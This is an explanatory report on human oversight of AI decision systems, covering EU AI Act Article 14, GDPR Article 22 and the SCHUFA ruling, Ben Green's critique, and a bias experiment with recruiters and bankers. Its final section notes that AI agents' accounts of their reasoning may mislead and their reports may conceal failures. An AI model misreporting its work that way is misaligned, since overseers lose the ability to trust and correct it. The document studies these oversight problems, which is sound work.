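Average skill is a poor predictor of whether a population can return to working without AI. In simulations that started with the same share of AI users and the same average skill, some populations gave up AI and others came to depend on it completely. The skill of people who still worked without AI counted about three times as much toward a return as the skill of AI users, because colleagues could see its results and it was not fading. A hospital that wants to be able to go back would therefore do better to keep a few doctors practising without AI than to rely on all its doctors remembering how they used to work.

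The model leaves out planning. The people in it copy whoever is doing well now, and no manager can tell them to stop. An organisation can also support its staff while they relearn the work, as the Finnish accounting company did. A freelance accountant who gave up the same software would have to relearn the work while competing with rivals who still used it.

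## The European Union's rule on human oversight

Governments might have to require employers to maintain their staff's unaided skills, because the practice costs money now and may not benefit the employer for years. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, instead requires human oversight of certain AI systems. Under Article 14, people must be able to monitor these systems and correct or stop them. The rule does not apply yet, and critics doubt that people can provide the oversight it requires.

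### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 covers AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Many qualify because of their purpose, such as recognising people remotely by their faces, choosing job applicants, scoring borrowers or deciding who gets public benefits. Others are safety components of products that need an independent safety check under EU law. Polyp-detection software would probably qualify this way, as a medical device.

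Most of the duties in Article 14 fall on the provider, the company that develops the system. According to the official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. It can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the organisation that will use it, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

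- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely, with a button or something similar

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and the Act requires only that overseers remain aware of it. Awareness probably helps a little. In Skitka's flight simulation, explaining the bias to participants beforehand reduced only one of the two kinds of error.

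A separate article requires the organisation using the system to ensure that overseers have competence, training, authority and support. This may matter more than the system's design, because lack of time and fear of supervisors seem to be among the reasons Polish clerks rarely changed a profile. A provider can add an override button, but it can't control how supervisors treat a clerk who uses it.

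The rule is strictest for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Suppose each checker would accept 40% of false matches. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept only 16%, but if the same resemblance fooled them both, the second check would add little. EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the uses where a false match could do the most harm.

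### Postponed to 2027 and 2028

According to the European Commission, the rules on high-risk systems, including the one on human oversight, were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027, depending on the system. The Commission proposed changes in November 2025, and the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026).

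Article 14 of the EU AI Act will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems in regulated products, under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Lawmakers explained the timing by saying that technical standards and the national bodies needed to check compliance were running late.

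Some older systems may never have to comply. If a system is already on the market or in use when the rules start, they apply to it only after a significant change to its design. A bank could therefore keep using a credit-scoring model from 2026 without meeting Article 14, as long as it made no significant design changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

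The amendments also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations that provide or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about it. Now they must take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. Lawmakers made the change partly because they considered the old duty a burden on small companies.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

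The word "solely" leaves a gap, because an organisation can put a person between an automated score and the decision. The CJEU, the EU's highest court, considered such a case in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that its customers made the decisions.

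The German court that referred the case saw that she might get no explanation from anyone. SCHUFA could say it had made no decision and so had nothing to explain, and the lender could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

The EU court ruled against SCHUFA on this point in December 2023. According to the National Law Review, calculating a score counts as an automated decision in itself if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the German court still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in the refusal, whether an exception applied and, if so, whether SCHUFA had met its conditions.

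Under the judgment, the score's influence matters more than who formally signs the decision. This is a better test, but influence is hard to prove. Proving it requires more than a high acceptance rate. It requires comparing decisions made with and without the score, as researchers did with the judge in Wisconsin.

### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

The best-known critique of these rules, Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), surveys 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 stress that people are free to depart from an algorithm's advice, and seven require "meaningful" human input.

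Green's first objection is that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. Restrictions on solely automated decisions do not cover many of the most disputed tools, because a person already makes the final decision in courts and child-welfare offices. Freedom to disagree with an algorithm helps only if people can tell when it is wrong, and Green finds that they usually cannot. Police in London, for example, judged facial recognition matches correct at three times the real rate. The policies that require meaningful input do not define it precisely, and the remedies they suggest, such as explanations, have mostly had disappointing results in experiments.

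His second objection is that a promise of oversight makes poor tools acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence because the lower court would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, since the score is useless if it may not change any sentence and has to be good enough for that purpose if it does.

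Human oversight also shifts blame onto the people who use a system. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a plainly wrong facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the software blamed the investigators. The chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Such a tool might still produce useful leads if officers checked every one, but its safety would then depend entirely on the checking. Green holds the people who chose the system more responsible than the officers who used it.

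He wants governments to keep the human reviewers, and he wants an agency to justify the tool in writing before adopting it. He would ban some uses outright. For the rest, the agency would consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone. If it needs little and the algorithm is reliable, the algorithm can do most of the work. In cases between these extremes, people should decide alone unless research shows that adding the algorithm helps.

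The agency would also have to test the proposed oversight. Developers would first watch members of the public use the tool in a laboratory, then watch the officials who would use it at work. An elected body or the public would review the evidence and decide whether to approve the tool, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve surveillance technology. If the tool were adopted, the agency would keep monitoring the officials who use it. In a policy brief on the draft AI Act, Walter (2023) similarly recommends using human overseers only where they have proved effective.

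Testing first is the strongest part of Green's proposal. The Colorado trial with child-welfare teams showed that an agency can run such tests with real cases and random assignment. Laboratory tests are quicker but can miss the complacency that develops after years of good advice, so the later monitoring is essential. The claim that oversight rules legitimise bad tools is harder to assess, because Green gives examples but cannot show how many agencies would have rejected a tool if they hadn't been able to promise human review.

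Green's first objection also now looks somewhat too general. The results for the mid-Atlantic judges support it, but those for the Colorado teams do not, and he acknowledges that screeners in Allegheny County overrode many errors.

Some regulators advise checking for token human review by measuring how often people disagree with the machine. As Green describes the guidance, a decision should count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the machine too often. This test has the same weakness as any acceptance rate, and a quota of disagreements would push people reviewing a very accurate tool to reject correct answers.

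### Recruiters and bankers with a biased AI

The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment, which involved 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

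First, 528 members of the public played the applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for a job, and decided how much of a loan's proceeds to return, which stood in for repaying a bank. The researchers trained AI models on the results. A "generic" AI used gender and nationality and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat, while a "fair" AI used neither.

In summer 2023, each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. The researchers randomly assigned 460 of them to have no AI, 474 to have the fair one and 477 to have the generic one. The screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, so users of the generic AI could see that being a woman lowered it. The researchers also warned these users that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

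| | Effect on choices between men and women |
|---|---|
| No AI | Favoured women |
| Fair AI | No clear preference |
| Generic AI | Favoured men |

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, and they did not follow either very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. Yet this weak influence was enough to turn a preference for women into a preference for men. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

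Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The low rate at which they followed profitable advice fits algorithm aversion. But the biased AI moved their decisions toward its recommendations even after an explicit warning, so they did not protect applicants from its bias. Their own preferences for certain kinds of applicant affected their choices about as much with either AI as with none, which eases the worry that people use a fair AI to discriminate more precisely.

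The professionals earned more if the person they chose performed well. According to the researchers, the instructions warned about discrimination but did not make preventing it part of the job. The experiment therefore shows what happens when overseers have other goals, as they usually do at work, and is weaker evidence about reviewers whose only task is to catch discrimination. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

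### Can better design and training fix oversight?

One could object to Green that oversight fails because organisations do it badly, and that better design and training could improve it. Green accepts that some improvement is likely. In EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre recommends improving oversight through rules on when to override the system, training, continuous monitoring, and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The evidence for individual measures varies a good deal.

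Explanations are popular with policymakers but have often failed to help people judge an algorithm's advice. Green cites experiments in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong advice, and one in which making the algorithm more transparent made people worse at spotting its errors. More recent studies found similar problems. Physicians in the 2026 study resisted wrong advice much less often when a citation seemed to support it. The generic AI influenced the professionals in Italy and Germany even though they could see exactly how it marked women down.

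Asking people to decide before they see the advice is more promising. In August 2026 Mitchell and colleagues noted that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own, and Green cites experiments in which deciding first improved results. But the West Point cadets answered first and still sometimes switched to wrong advice. Deciding first also takes time, because the person has to do the whole task, and it cannot help an analyst whose software has already chosen which images she sees.

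Planted errors, as in the reliance drills described earlier, test whether reviewers are paying attention. An office would have to correct the errors before they affected anyone, and it would need many of them to estimate a reviewer's detection rate precisely. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. If she catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. The drills would also give reviewers the feedback that the interviewed professionals lacked, though there is still little direct evidence that drills improve later decisions.

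The evidence for workload limits is mostly indirect. Time pressure makes people more likely to follow a machine, and Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must repeatedly confirm an AI agent's actions stop reading what they confirm. The arithmetic alone is a good argument for a limit. If a proper check takes ten minutes, one person can do 42 in a seven-hour day. An office that gives each reviewer 200 cases a day would do better to choose 42 to check properly than to record all 200 as reviewed.

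American states also rely on human review. A 2020 law in Washington State, which Green discusses, lets public agencies use facial recognition in some situations, but only if high-impact decisions "are subject to meaningful human review". Regulations that California's privacy agency finalised in 2025 define human involvement more precisely: the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A business that meets this standard avoids the rules on automated decisions, which gives it a reason to add reviewers, as Article 22 does. Meeting these conditions does not show that the reviewer catches errors.

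### AI agents and the people who supervise them

Even well-designed oversight may weaken over time. Mitchell and colleagues argue that using AI agents erodes the abilities a supervisor needs. An agent does the work that would have made its user look for evidence, compare explanations and build up knowledge of the task, so the user becomes less able to judge whether the agent did it properly. People then rely on shortcuts. In one study they cite, experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed automated tests.

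Agents are also harder to check than a single risk score. The user has to approve actions, follow a plan with many steps and anticipate damage while pursuing her own goal. The agent's account of its own reasoning may be misleading, and its reports may conceal failures. Mitchell and colleagues add that, because developers commonly train AI models on human feedback, tired or less skilled users who approve bad work may teach later systems to produce more of it.

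Each step is plausible, but nobody has yet followed the same supervisors through the whole process. The evidence on lost skill is also more mixed than the argument implies, since people in some experiments learned more with AI or lost no skill. The feedback loop depends on developers using such approvals without checking them, and they could check them by having independent experts grade a sample.

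Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add deliberate pauses and displays that help users catch up on what an agent is doing. They also want employers to rotate supervisors and preserve their knowledge of the work, and to train staff to recognise fatigue. Article 14 covers some of the design measures, at least for high-risk systems. But it does not explicitly require anyone to test whether overseers can still judge a case without the machine, or to give them the regular unaided practice that pilots get. The Commission is due to issue guidelines on applying the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, and could recommend both the testing and the practice.
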